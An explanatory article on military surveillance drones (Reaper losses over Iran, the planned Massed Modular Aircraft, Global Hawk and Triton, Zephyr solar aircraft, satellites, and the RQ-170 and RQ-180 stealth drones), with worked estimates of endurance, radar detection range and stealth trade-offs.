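The same gap weakens Wilsbach's comparison. Reapers may have made the most strikes largely because they spent the most time over Iran. In a count of strikes, a Hellfire that hits a lorry also counts the same as a heavy bomb that destroys a bunker. The American command has declined to break down its flights in detail, so neither side can settle the matter with public figures.

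Israel also lost drones in its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, but reported no crewed aircraft lost over Iran. Its MALE drones hunted missile launchers there after crewed jets had attacked many of the air-defence sites. On 18 June, the Israeli military confirmed that a surface-to-air missile had brought down one of its drones. Iran showed the wreckage of a Hermes 900, a propeller drone with about a quarter of the Reaper's maximum weight. The drones again had the job that required them to stay longest, so their losses alone do not show how vulnerable they were per hour.

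### The argument for cheap aircraft in large numbers

The Defense Innovation Unit argues that commanders with expensive drones must either keep them outside missile range, where they see and hit less, or send them in and lose aircraft that cannot easily be replaced. With attritable drones, which are cheap enough to lose, commanders could send in many at once.

The plan to buy a cheaper aircraft only works if that aircraft survives long enough. A $10 million drone that lasts a third as long as a $30 million one costs the same per hour of patrol, and it needs more aircraft, more deliveries and more people to prepare them. *Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program* (Wolfe, 2026) calls the new drone's survivability a central question for the programme. The published requirements do not specify a level of stealth.

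The Defense Innovation Unit also expects a constant presence of drones to make an enemy use up "expensive anti-aircraft missiles" faster than it can replace them. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*, supports this by citing the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where defenders ran out of interceptors before attackers ran out of drones. But most of those drones cost far less than the missiles fired at them. The new aircraft will cost at least $10 million each, and in the same request the unit blames the Reaper's troubles on "increasingly low-cost antiaircraft capabilities". An enemy with cheap missiles could therefore keep shooting down the new drones for a long time.

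Niemi has also suggested limiting the cost of each loss by removing a drone's expensive sensors before it flies into a dangerous area. But those sensors were much of what made the Reaper useful over Iran. Cantwell says that the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the cheap one-way attack drones that American forces used against Iran lack the sensors to complete a kill chain alone. A successor without the expensive sensors would have the same weakness unless several flew together and shared data from their different sensors.

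### The Massed Modular Aircraft

The planned successor is called the Massed Modular Aircraft. "Modular" means that crews can swap sensors, weapons and other equipment in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit's main requests are:

- a payload of at least 1,270 kg, compared with 1,701 kg for the Reaper
- a combat radius of at least 4,260 km with that payload, and a one-way range of at least 14,800 km for moving between bases
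- a speed of at least 370 km/h, about the same as the Reaper's
- a runway no longer than about 1,830 metres
- one operator for several aircraft
- the ability to taxi, take off, land and divert when the satellite link is badly degraded or gone.

The range is the hardest of these requirements to meet at a low price. Flying 4,260 km each way at 370 km/h takes 23 hours, without any time over the target. By the earlier estimate, a Reaper can fly for about 19 hours with half the required weight of weapons. The Defense Innovation Unit is therefore asking for an aircraft that carries a heavy load further than the Reaper could and costs less, though it describes many of the requirements as open to trade-offs.

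Niemi expects the replacement to be fairly conventional, with long wings, probably a turboprop engine and little new technology. He told reporters in September that "what makes the MQ-9 special has nothing to do with the aircraft itself" (Breaking Defense, *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster*, 2026). The manufacturer disagrees, saying others struggle to match the Reaper's combination of endurance, payload, sensors and reliability.

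The software may change more than the airframe. Niemi wants operators to control several aircraft, possibly from different manufacturers, through one interface with a mouse and keyboard. DefenseScoop's *Air Force to begin concept refinement of MQ-9 replacement* (2026) reports that the Air Force may reuse the software architecture it developed for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and that the drones could fly alone or in a larger swarm. The published requirements include autonomy for flying and controlling the aircraft, but not for selecting and attacking targets.

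The target price is about $10 million, half of what the Air Force hopes to pay for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. That covers only the airframe, and sensors and other systems cost extra, according to *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026). Comparing it with the $30 million to $50 million price of an equipped Reaper therefore overstates the saving. The Reaper's 2020 contract price, about $20 million after inflation, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the new aircraft would cost about half as much as a Reaper, still a large saving if the manufacturers can meet the target.

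The planned number of aircraft grew quickly. In July, the goal was 20 ready for operations by fiscal year 2031. On 3 September, Niemi spoke of at least 180 in total. Later that month, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032.

In December, the Defense Innovation Unit chose seven companies to develop prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026). One is General Atomics, whose design is called Wildfire. The others are Anduril, Chaos Industries, Grid Aero, Otto Aerospace, Shield AI and Swarm Aero. They share $150 million, an average of about $21 million each.

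The dates are hard to reconcile. In September, Major General Joseph Kunkel of the Defense Innovation Unit wanted a prototype within a year and large numbers in service within three years. The December schedule sets a design review for early 2027 and the first test flights for late 2028. That leaves little more than a year to test the prototypes, choose among them and deliver 100 aircraft by the end of 2029. The Air Force also plans to request money for purchases in fiscal year 2028, which begins about a year before those flights. The Defense Innovation Unit says the Air Force will assess the prototypes before it makes further funding decisions, so the Air Force has a goal of 500 aircraft but has not ordered them.

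### Why the gap will last for years

General Atomics closed the MQ-9A production line in 2025, after the Air Force confirmed that it would not buy any more. The company has fewer than ten unused or company-owned aircraft to sell, including about five it could build from spare parts. The Air Force has received money to start buying some of them.

Old Reapers will not help much either. A company spokesman said some were at the Air Force's storage site in Arizona and could return to service, but the Air Force told Trevithick and Altman that the site had none and that it had never restored a Reaper to service. Technicians there have stripped more than 50 retired Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessors, for parts that keep the remaining Reapers flying.

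General Atomics still makes the larger MQ-9B, but it is already building about 100 of them for ten NATO countries, and any American order would have to fit around those. Niemi called it a misconception that the Air Force could arrive with "a big fat check" and get 100 in a year, and said the budget would not allow many anyway. McDonald (2026), in *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*, quotes him as saying there are "not a lot of good options" for replacing the lost aircraft immediately.

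In May, Tabor told senators that the remaining 135 or so Reapers could still meet every combat requirement. By mid-August, the Air Force had lost at least 15 more.

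## Global Hawk, Triton and solar aircraft

Reapers had to circle within reach of air defences to find launchers in Iran. High-altitude long-endurance (HALE) drones can often watch from further away. The two main American models are the Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk and the MQ-4C Triton, a version of the Global Hawk that the Navy uses to watch the sea. Northrop Grumman makes both, and neither carries weapons.

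### What altitude is good for

The Earth's curve limits how far any sensor can see. For an aircraft at a given height, the distance to the horizon is roughly:

distance = √(2 × Earth's radius × height)

From 16,000 metres, the horizon is √(2 × 6,371 × 16) ≈ 452 km away, taking the Earth's radius as 6,371 km. From a Reaper at 7,500 metres, it is 309 km away. The distance grows with the square root of altitude, so an aircraft has to fly four times as high to see twice as far.

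Flying higher also improves the view well short of the horizon, because the sensor looks down at a steeper angle. A 100-metre hill 200 km away hides about 4.6 km of ground behind it from a sensor at 7,500 metres, but only about 1.6 km from one at 16,000 metres.

A drone 100 km outside a border can therefore see, in principle, about 350 km into the country. In practice, its sensors don't reach as far as the horizon. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026), a Triton can cover 7 million square kilometres in a mission of up to 24 hours. At the Global Hawk's speed of 570 km/h, that is a strip about 510 km wide, or 255 km on each side.

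The long line of sight from 16,000 metres also allows ground radar to detect the aircraft from more than 400 km away. Height protects a drone from guns and shoulder-fired missiles, but large surface-to-air missiles can climb higher.

The other difficulty is thin air. At 16,000 metres the air is about a seventh as dense as at sea level, so a given wing has to move about 2.7 times as fast to produce the same lift. The engine also gets less air and loses thrust. Designers use very long wings because the drag that comes from producing lift falls with the square of the wingspan. The Global Hawk is 14.5 metres long and has a wingspan of almost 40 metres.

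### How long a jet can stay up

The Reaper's propeller engine burns fuel roughly in proportion to power. A jet engine burns it roughly in proportion to thrust, so its specific fuel consumption is the weight of fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust. As with the Reaper, the thrust needed is weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, so:

fuel burned per hour = specific fuel consumption × weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

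The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a lighter aircraft burns less. Adding up the hours from a full tank to an empty one gives a natural logarithm (ln):

endurance = (lift-to-drag ratio ÷ specific fuel consumption) × ln(take-off weight ÷ weight without fuel)

The Global Hawk's maximum take-off weight is 14,628 kg. The other inputs are assumptions: 7,700 kg of fuel, a lift-to-drag ratio of 30 and a specific fuel consumption of 0.65 per hour.

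1. Weight without fuel: 14,628 − 7,700 = 6,928 kg
2. Logarithm: ln(14,628 ÷ 6,928) ≈ 0.747
3. Endurance: 30 ÷ 0.65 × 0.747 ≈ 34.5 hours

The published figure is "32+" hours, and a real flight also needs fuel for the climb and a reserve for landing. The estimate depends heavily on the wing. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 25, the same aircraft would stay up for less than 29 hours.

On these assumptions, the Global Hawk burns about 317 kg of fuel an hour at the start of a flight and 150 kg an hour at the end. The first half of the fuel lasts 14 hours and the second half more than 20. Each extra kilogram of fuel therefore adds less endurance than the one before, as it does for the extended-range Reaper.

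The formula does not include speed, so a jet can fly faster without losing endurance as long as its lift-to-drag ratio stays the same. In thin air, the best ratio comes at a higher speed. This makes the Global Hawk much better than the Reaper at watching distant places. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it can patrol for 24 hours at a distance of 1,200 miles (about 1,930 km). An unarmed Reaper could patrol there for less than 17 hours, because it would spend more than ten flying there and back.

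The Global Hawk's crew gives the aircraft a route, and software flies it, including take-off and landing. One pilot handles departure and return, while another pilot and a sensor operator run the mission. The remaining Air Force version, Block 40, carries a radar that can track moving vehicles and cruise missiles while making images of the ground. A moving vehicle slightly changes the frequency of the radar echo, so software can distinguish the vehicle from the ground around it. People still have to identify the vehicle, and any attack has to come from another aircraft.

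### Two losses near Iran

In June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4A, an early Global Hawk that the Navy was using to prepare for the Triton. According to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026), US Central Command said the aircraft was in international airspace about 34 km from the Iranian coast. The missile reportedly came from near Goruk, in southern Iran. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which extends about 22 km from the coast, and soon put the wreckage on display.

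Even by the American account, the drone was far closer to Iran than it needed to be to keep the country within its horizon. The shipping lanes around the Strait of Hormuz run near the Iranian coast, and identifying a ship by camera requires flying much closer than detecting it by radar. Altitude is therefore least useful when the target is close to air defences.

The second loss is harder to explain. On 9 April 2026, after the ceasefire with Iran had taken effect, a Triton was returning to its base in Sicily from a mission over the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Its transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity and status, sent code 7400, meaning a lost link, and reportedly changed to 7700, a general emergency. The Triton descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet (about 15,850 to 2,900 metres) in just under 15 minutes before its signal stopped. Near the end of the descent, it appeared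 to be heading towards Iran.

The Navy confirmed the crash five days later in a one-line entry in an accident summary, and withheld the location. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed*, found no sign of hostile fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* ruled out neither enemy fire nor a mechanical fault.

Jamming alone is a poor explanation, because a drone that loses its link should follow preset instructions, which would not normally include a descent into the sea. The Aviationist at first suggested that physical damage or a more elaborate attack might have stopped the lost-link procedure from working, but also mentioned an onboard malfunction as a possibility. It later said equipment failure was more likely than outside interference.

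The Triton descended at about 14 metres per second. With the lift-to-drag ratio of 30 assumed above, an intact aircraft gliding without engine power would descend at only about 5 metres per second at cruising height, so engine failure alone does not explain the descent well. An aircraft that had broken up would have fallen much faster. The Triton was probably still producing lift, which would be consistent with a control fault, partial damage or a deliberate emergency descent. The Navy does not appear to have published a cause by early December 2026.

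The Triton cost just over $238 million, about as much as eight MQ-9Bs. The Navy had received 20 by 2025, so it lost a twentieth of its fleet in one crash. Another had been seriously damaged during maintenance in December 2025. The Navy once planned to buy 68 Tritons but now plans 27, and the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes no new ones.

The programme already had problems before the crash. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy’s Management of the MQ‑4C Triton Unmanned Aircraft Program’s* (2025) found that the Navy had not managed the aircraft's operational capabilities effectively. But commanders evidently still needed the aircraft, since another Triton was over the Persian Gulf on 14 April.

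### The Air Force wants to retire it, Congress refuses

The Air Force has been trying to retire Global Hawks since 2012. At first it wanted to retire the Block 30 version, which carries cameras, radar and receivers for radio signals, and keep the U-2, a crewed spy plane that first flew in the 1950s. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, said the drone had "priced itself out of" the mission, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Congress blocked the plan, citing commanders' need for surveillance.

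For fiscal 2015 the Air Force instead proposed keeping the Global Hawk and retiring the U-2. Congress blocked that too. It eventually let the Air Force retire the older Global Hawks, and some of them now collect data from hypersonic missile tests.

In 2022, the Air Force said it would retire its last nine Global Hawks, all Block 40s, in fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk drones headed for retirement in FY27* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the money should go to "connected, survivable platforms". The following year Congress banned their retirement until 30 September 2028. It has since extended the ban twice, to 2029 and then to 2030, as the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* show.

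The law also requires a fleet of at least 10, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts nine. The U.S. Code's *Policy; composition; aircraft authorization* makes an exception for aircraft that are not worth repairing, which may explain the difference.

The Air Force is right that a Global Hawk would be in great danger near a country with modern air defences. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in 2022, but added that none of the American surveillance aircraft were survivable in a war with such a country. She wanted to keep the Block 40 Global Hawks as a stopgap because the Air Force was also retiring its JSTARS aircraft, crewed radar planes that tracked vehicles on the ground.

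Congress has the better case until the replacement is ready. Most surveillance happens outside a major war, when an adversary can see the drone but has reasons not to shoot. Retiring the fleet early would give up that surveillance to prepare for a war that may not come. Congress's case weakens if paying for nine old aircraft delays their successor, which may be a stealthy drone. Defense Daily's *Air Force Weighs Planned Global Hawk Block 40 Retirements and Replacement Fielding* linked the retirement date to a classified replacement.

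Recent decisions suggest the Air Force expects to keep using the Global Hawk for now. Its fiscal 2027 budget request would retire all 23 remaining U-2s without naming a substitute, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire* does not list the Global Hawk among the retirements. The Block 40 Global Hawk could fill only part of the gap left by the U-2, because it lacks the cameras and signals receivers of the retired Block 30.

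In May 2026 the Air Force also moved three Global Hawks permanently from Guam to Japan. They had already been going there every summer to avoid typhoons (Satam, 2026, *Guam’s RQ-4B Global Hawks Permanently Relocate to Yokota Air Base*), since HALE drones, which fly above most weather, still have to take off and land in it.

### Staying up on sunlight

A solar-electric aircraft can stay up much longer than a jet because it doesn't have to carry its fuel. Each day its solar cells must collect enough energy to keep it flying until sunset and to charge the batteries that keep it flying until dawn.

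The record holder is Zephyr, built by AALTO, a British subsidiary of Airbus. It has a 25-metre wingspan but a mass of only 70 kg, according to Aerospace America, and flies at around 21,000 metres. AALTO doesn't publish a full energy budget, but a rough one is possible with these assumptions:

- a speed of 25 metres per second and a lift-to-drag ratio of 25
- motors and propellers that turn 75% of the electricity into useful thrust
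- 100 watts for the electronics and payload
- batteries that deliver 0.4 kWh per kilogram
- solar cells that turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity.

The aircraft weighs 687 newtons, so flying takes 687 × 25 ÷ 25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 920 watts. The electronics bring the total to about 1 kilowatt.

| | Near the equator | Latitude of Kyiv, late December |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the night | 12 hours | 16 hours |
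| Energy needed for the night | 12 kWh | 16 kWh |
| Battery mass | 30 kg | 40 kg |
| Energy to collect each day, with charging losses | 25 kWh | 26 kWh |
| Sunlight on a level square metre each day | 10 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Solar cells needed | about 13 m² | about 65 m² |

A wing 25 metres long and a little over a metre wide has plenty of room for 13 square metres of cells, but less than half the area needed over Kyiv in December. Tilting some cells towards the low sun would help, but probably not enough. An aircraft like Zephyr can therefore stay up for months in the tropics, or further north in summer, but not over most of Europe all year round.

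The other limit is battery weight, which in this estimate is more than 40% of the aircraft's mass even near the equator. With cells that stored 0.25 kWh per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 48 kg and leave 22 kg for the wing, motors, solar cells and payload. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *HAPS Aircraft Sets 67-Day Continuous Flight Record Powered by Amprius Batteries* (2025), AALTO used lithium-ion batteries with silicon anodes for the 2025 record flight because they store more energy for their weight. The aircraft can also save battery power by climbing during the day and sinking at night. A descent of 3,000 metres would save about 45 minutes' worth.

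### Record flights that ended in crashes

Zephyr's endurance has grown quickly. An earlier model flew for just over 14 days, and in 2018 a newer one reached almost 26, according to The Engineer's *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight*. A flight in 2022 lasted 64 days. The next record flight took off from Kenya on 20 February 2025, crossed to Australian airspace and lasted 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes.

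AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) says the flight "terminated safely" over the Indian Ocean, but Aerospace America reports that AALTO had to ditch the aircraft and was still investigating why. The 2022 aircraft was also lost, when it hit severe turbulence in a storm during its descent. Zephyr has landed intact in Kenya after a 13-day flight, but its two longest flights both ended with the loss of the aircraft.

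The wing has to be extremely light, which makes it fragile in the lower atmosphere. The aircraft must wait for calm weather to climb and to land, so operators cannot set the landing date of a two-month flight before takeoff. Near the equator, storms where the trade winds meet can disturb even the stratosphere. After the 2022 crash, AALTO wrote new control software that counters turbulence by moving the elevator and rudder automatically and running the two propellers at different speeds. The 2025 aircraft used this software and crossed the storm belt twice. AALTO is aiming for flights of 200 days.

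Zephyr can carry only a few kilograms of payload, compared with 1,361 kg for the Global Hawk. It also has little electrical power to spare. In the estimate above, every extra 100 watts that a sensor uses through the night requires another 3 kg of battery, so Zephyr cannot run a powerful radar like the Global Hawk's.

A camera or a communications relay is more realistic. Airbus' *Persistent, high-resolution earth observation* describes a camera for such aircraft that can send live video and cover up to 7,500 square kilometres, a circle of 49 km radius. The camera would be useful for watching a border or a port, but this area is about a thousandth of what a Triton can cover in a day. Strong winds could also push an aircraft flying at 90 km/h away from its station.

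### How much satellites can take over

Satellites can photograph the middle of a country without entering its airspace, and ordinary surface-to-air missiles can't reach them. But a satellite 500 km up travels at about 7.6 km per second. If it needs to be at least 20 degrees above the horizon for a useful view, it can watch a given place for only about five minutes at a time.

Continuous coverage therefore takes many satellites. At that height and angle, each one covers about 0.7% of the Earth's surface, so covering all of it would take at least 150, and more in practice because the areas they cover have to overlap. A satellite in geostationary orbit would stay over the same place, but from 36,000 km away it would see far less detail.

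Distance is a particular problem for radar, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. An echo from 500 km away is nearly 40 times weaker than one from 200 km, a plausible distance to a Global Hawk's target. A satellite needs a larger antenna, more power or more time to compensate. Its software must also pick out a lorry doing 60 km/h while the satellite moves hundreds of times faster.

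The United States is trying to solve these problems. In 2021, the Space Force revealed a secret programme for satellites that track vehicles on the ground, partly to replace JSTARS. Other satellites are supposed to track aircraft and replace the E-7 Wedgetail, a planned crewed radar plane. Congress has again been reluctant to give up the aircraft before the satellites are ready. Its compromise defence bill for fiscal 2026 protected the Wedgetail, according to Breaking Defense's *Compromise NDAA protects Wedgetail, greenlights Black Hawk multiyear buys* (2025).

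Satellites can already take over much of the routine photography, and a large enough constellation could also follow vehicles. Recording hours of live video of one place and collecting weak radio signals are harder to do from orbit, because both benefit from a sensor that stays close. Pettyjohn expected the Air Force to replace the Global Hawk by combining data from satellites, fighters such as the F-35, and perhaps a secret aircraft that could fly inside defended airspace.

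## Stealth drones: RQ-170, RQ-180 and Russia's S-70

An aircraft spying inside defended airspace has to go undetected for hours, which neither the Reaper nor the Global Hawk can do. The United States has a stealth drone for this job, the RQ-170 Sentinel, and almost certainly a much larger one that it does not acknowledge. Russia has built a few stealthy S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") strike drones, and its own forces shot one down.

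### The fourth-root rule

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. The waves spread out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the radar receives a signal that weakens with the fourth power of distance. U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation* gives the full relationship:

received power = transmitted power × antenna gains × wavelength² × cross-section ÷ ((4π)³ × distance⁴)

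An antenna's gain measures how tightly it concentrates power in one direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory defines a target's radar cross-section as the area that would produce the same echo as the target if it caught the radar's power and scattered it equally in all directions.

The radar detects the target once the received power reaches the weakest signal it can pick out. For a given radar, that makes the range proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section:

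detection range = constant × cross-section^(1/4)

Radar detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's cross-section. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary aircraft with a cross-section of 10 m² at 300 km. Cutting the cross-section a thousandfold, to 0.01 m², multiplies the range by the fourth root of 1/1,000, or about 0.178, which reduces it to about 53 km.

| Cut in cross-section | Detection range | Warning if the aircraft flies straight in at 700 km/h |
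|---|---|---|
| none | 300 km | 26 minutes |
| 10 times | 169 km | 14 minutes |
| 100 times | 95 km | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 53 km | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 30 km | 3 minutes |

The thousandfold cut opens gaps between radars, although they can still detect the aircraft at shorter range. A defender would need two of these radars to cover a 1,000 km border against the ordinary aircraft and ten against the stealthy one. More powerful radars are a poor solution because detection range grows only with the fourth root of power, so restoring the 300 km range would take a thousand times the power.

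### Shape, materials and the flying wing

Most of the reduction in radar reflections comes from shape. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ranks shape above materials. Designers angle the surfaces to reflect radar waves away from the radar, and align the edges so that the remaining strong reflections go in only a few directions. Absorbent coatings turn some of the remaining energy into heat.

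The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine reflect radar waves strongly. Designers therefore put the engine inside the airframe, often behind a curved duct with its intake on top, hidden from radar on the ground. They also put the weapons inside.

Many stealth drones are flying wings, with no tail and no separate fuselage. A vertical fin would form a right-angled corner with the wing, and such a corner reflects radar waves back to their source. Leaving out the fin and fuselage also reduces drag, which raises the lift-to-drag ratio and so the endurance. The thick middle of the wing has room for fuel, engines and sensors.

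The disadvantage of a flying wing is that it has no fin to keep its nose pointing forwards. A computer has to make constant small corrections with the control surfaces, even when a pilot is in charge. Software can also allow a lighter wing by reducing the loads on it. Parsch (2024), in *Northrop Grumman P-ISR / "RQ-180"*, describes wind-tunnel tests of a long, thin stealthy wing in which automatic controls reduced the peak bending loads by 60%.

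### What stealth does not hide

Stealth shaping works better from some directions than from others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999) uses a simplified stealth aircraft whose radar cross-section is 15 decibels, or about 32 times, smaller from the front and rear than from the side. A radar that detects such an aircraft head-on at 53 km would detect it from the side at about 126 km. A bomber can keep its nose or tail towards the most dangerous radars for much of its mission, but a surveillance drone flies in circles or ovals and so repeatedly exposes its sides to them.

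Stealth also works less well against low-frequency radar. When the wavelength is a metre or more, it is close to the size of parts of the aircraft, so the aircraft's angled shape and thin coatings weaken the echo less. But these radars usually give only a rough position, so the defender still needs a more precise sensor to guide a missile.

An infrared sensor can sometimes do that job, because a jet engine is hot against the cold sky. It also gives the target little warning, as Reaper crews found over Yemen. Infrared radiation travels only one way, from the aircraft to the sensor, and weakens with the square of distance. Halving it therefore cuts the sensor's range by about 30%, while halving the radar cross-section cuts a radar's range by 16%. Clouds and damp air shorten the infrared sensor's range further. Designers can mix cold air into the exhaust and hide the nozzle above the wing, but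 they cannot cut an engine's heat a thousandfold.

Matisek (2026), in *Stealth isn't Strategy*, expects stealth aircraft such as the F-35 fighter to become detectable decades before their planned retirement around 2070. He could be right, since a defender can combine low-frequency radars, infrared sensors and radars that look from several sides. But detection is only the first step in attacking an aircraft. In the magazine's 1999 simulation of a high-altitude raid on a capital, an ordinary aircraft was exposed to valid missile shots for 29 minutes and a stealthy one for eight, so stealth greatly reduced the exposure but did not make the aircraft safe.

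### Does radio silence require autonomy?

The drone's own radio can also reveal it. Its signal travels only one way to a listener on the ground, while a radar's signal must reach the drone and return as an echo. The Air Force Academy's example radar transmits a megawatt and can just detect a target with a radar cross-section of 0.001 m² at 84 km. At that distance, the echo is as weak as the signal from an 11-microwatt transmitter on the drone. A one-watt radio transmitting equally in all directions would produce a signal almost 90,000 times stronger than the echo.

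The need for radio silence is the basis of a common argument for autonomy. A crew that flies a drone by hand needs a constant stream of video and flight data from it. A drone that must stay radio-silent cannot send that stream, so software must fly it.

The argument is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because a radar receiver can be matched to the echo of its own signal, while a listener has to search for an unknown one. A stealth drone would also point its antenna up at a satellite and spread its signal thinly over many frequencies. If a ten-watt transmitter leaked towards the ground only a hundredth of what an all-round antenna would send there, the leak would still be about 9,000 times stronger than the echo, but it could be very hard to pick out from background noise. How well American links avoid detection in practice is secret.

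Tacit Blue, a crewed American test aircraft that first flew in 1982, also showed that a stealthy aircraft can use radar and transmit data. Its large radar and data link emitted signals that were hard to intercept. According to Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *RQ-180's Likely Role Over Iran Foreshadowed By Secret Cold War Stealth*, the aircraft could watch an area for hours and send its findings home in near-real time.

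Quartz, a secret American drone project of the 1980s, would have gone much further towards autonomy, according to the same article. The drone was supposed to fly from the United States, circle over the Soviet Union and track mobile nuclear missiles, without a pilot controlling it from moment to moment. It needed this autonomy partly for stealth, but also because it had to work during a nuclear war, when nobody could count on the satellites that relayed its data.

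Air Force officials distrusted the idea so much that they reportedly insisted on a pilot in the prototype and a removable two-seat cockpit in the final design. Other agencies added their own demands, until the price passed $1 billion per aircraft. The programme ended in December 1992.

The need for radio silence is a good reason to let a drone fly itself, as most large drones already can, but a much weaker reason to let software choose targets. A drone does not reveal itself by receiving orders, and it can report in short bursts. A one-megabyte compressed photograph takes eight seconds to send at one megabit per second, and the reply can be a single word. Commanders could therefore still have a person approve each attack, though this would require a short transmission and some delay. If the enemy jams the link completely, commanders must choose between giving up the attack and trusting the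 software.

### RQ-170: a small fleet and a famous loss

Lockheed Martin's RQ-170 is an unarmed flying wing. Observers first spotted it in Afghanistan in 2007, and the Air Force acknowledged it two years later. TWZ's *Lockheed Confirms RQ-170 Sentinel Spy Drones Took Part In Maduro Capture Mission* (2026) puts the fleet at 20 to 30 aircraft, all under a wing based in Nevada. RQ-170s are understood to have watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan before the American raid in 2011, and they monitored Iran's nuclear programme.

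In December 2011, an RQ-170 came down in Iran, which put it on display largely intact. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In the most detailed Iranian version, jamming cut the control link, the drone headed back to its base automatically, and false GPS signals led it to land in Iran instead.

GPS spoofing could work against an autonomous aircraft because the software that flies it home depends on accurate position data. It would also have been difficult, since military GPS signals are encrypted and a well-designed drone checks them against its own motion sensors. No public evidence has settled whether Iran spoofed the drone or it malfunctioned. The answer would help in judging the drone's stealth. Iran would have needed to know roughly where the drone was to spoof it, whereas a broken drone could have come down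 undetected.

Defense One's *Lockheed CEO* (2026) reports that Iran later used the captured RQ-170 as a model for some of its Shahed drones. These were flying wings like the original, not the cheap triangular Shahed-136 that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities.

The RQ-170's most recent known mission was in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Videos appeared to show two of the drones landing in Puerto Rico afterwards. Later that month, Lockheed's chief executive, James Taiclet, told investors that RQ-170s had taken part. An Air Force spokesperson would not confirm their involvement.

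Taiclet didn't explain what the drones had done. TWZ suggests that they followed Maduro's movements beforehand and sent live pictures during the raid, which is plausible but a guess. The mission is a poor test of stealth because, although Venezuela had Russian S-300 air-defence missiles, American forces bombed air defences that night and probably jammed them too. Any flights in the weeks before the raid would have been a better test, but nobody has disclosed them.

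### RQ-180: what the Larissa pictures show

The larger American drone has no official name. In 2013, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that Northrop Grumman had built a stealthy, long-range surveillance drone, which the magazine called the RQ-180. Its reporters had pieced the story together from satellite images, financial disclosures and gaps in the Air Force's known fleet, according to Dillow's *How Northrop Grumman is winning the military's super stealth drone race* (2013). WGBH's *Secret U.S. Stealth Drone Flies Out Of The Shadows* (2013) quotes an Air Force spokeswoman's reply that the service "does not discuss this program".

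Most of the detailed history of the RQ-180 comes from a 2023 book by the aviation historian Peter Merlin, which Parsch summarises. Merlin dates the first flight to the night of 3 August 2010, counts nine test aircraft by 2016 and reports that one crashed that December. Parsch says no reliable specifications exist.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, people near Larissa Air Base in Greece photographed and filmed a large, dark flying wing. A local news site took it for a B-2 bomber and reported that it had landed with a fault. In early April, Greek aircraft spotter Efthymios Siakaras filmed it from almost directly below. *New Views Of Massive RQ-180 Stealth Drone Flying Over Greece* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) and The Aviationist's *Lady of Larissa Flies Again* (2026) examine the new videos in detail.

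| | What the pictures show | What analysts infer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | a flying wing with a single point at the rear | the RQ-180 or a later version |
| Sensors | two windows angled left and right, and a bulge under the belly | cameras behind the windows and a large radar in the bulge |
| Size | wide-set landing gear that looks like an F-15 fighter's | a wingspan of about 40 metres or more |
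| Performance | long wings and a very smooth shape | a ceiling above 18,000 metres and an endurance of days |
| Mission | daytime flights around Larissa | surveillance of Iran |

The identification relies on ruling out other aircraft. The B-2 has a saw-toothed rear edge, the new B-21 bomber has different landing gear, and the RQ-170 has differently shaped wings. Israel reportedly has a similar drone, but it appears to be smaller, and from Israel, Greece is in the opposite direction from Iran. Bill Sweetman, a veteran aviation reporter, concluded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mysterious Drone Sighting in Greece Leads to RQ-180 Speculation* that the aircraft was "more than likely" an RQ-180.

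The Aviationist's *Could This Be Our Best Ever Look at America's Elusive RQ-180?* (2026) went further and called it a certain match. That is too strong, because there is no confirmed picture of an RQ-180 for comparison. In *Debrief*, Trimble and Norris, whose magazine broke the story in 2013, treat the RQ-180 as only one candidate. Sweetman's wording seems about right.

The landing gear sets only a rough upper limit on the drone's weight. An F-15EX can take off at 36.7 tonnes and a Global Hawk at 14.6, so a drone with similar gear could be very heavy. But manufacturers often reuse proven parts in aircraft they build in small numbers, so the drone may weigh less than its gear could support.

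The jet endurance formula used for the Global Hawk can also test whether an endurance of "days" is plausible. With the same lift-to-drag ratio of 30 and engine efficiency, fuel would have to make up 65% of take-off weight for a two-day flight, compared with 53% in the Global Hawk estimate. An aircraft with no crew and no bomb bay might carry that much. Three days would require 79%, which leaves too little for the airframe, engines and sensors.

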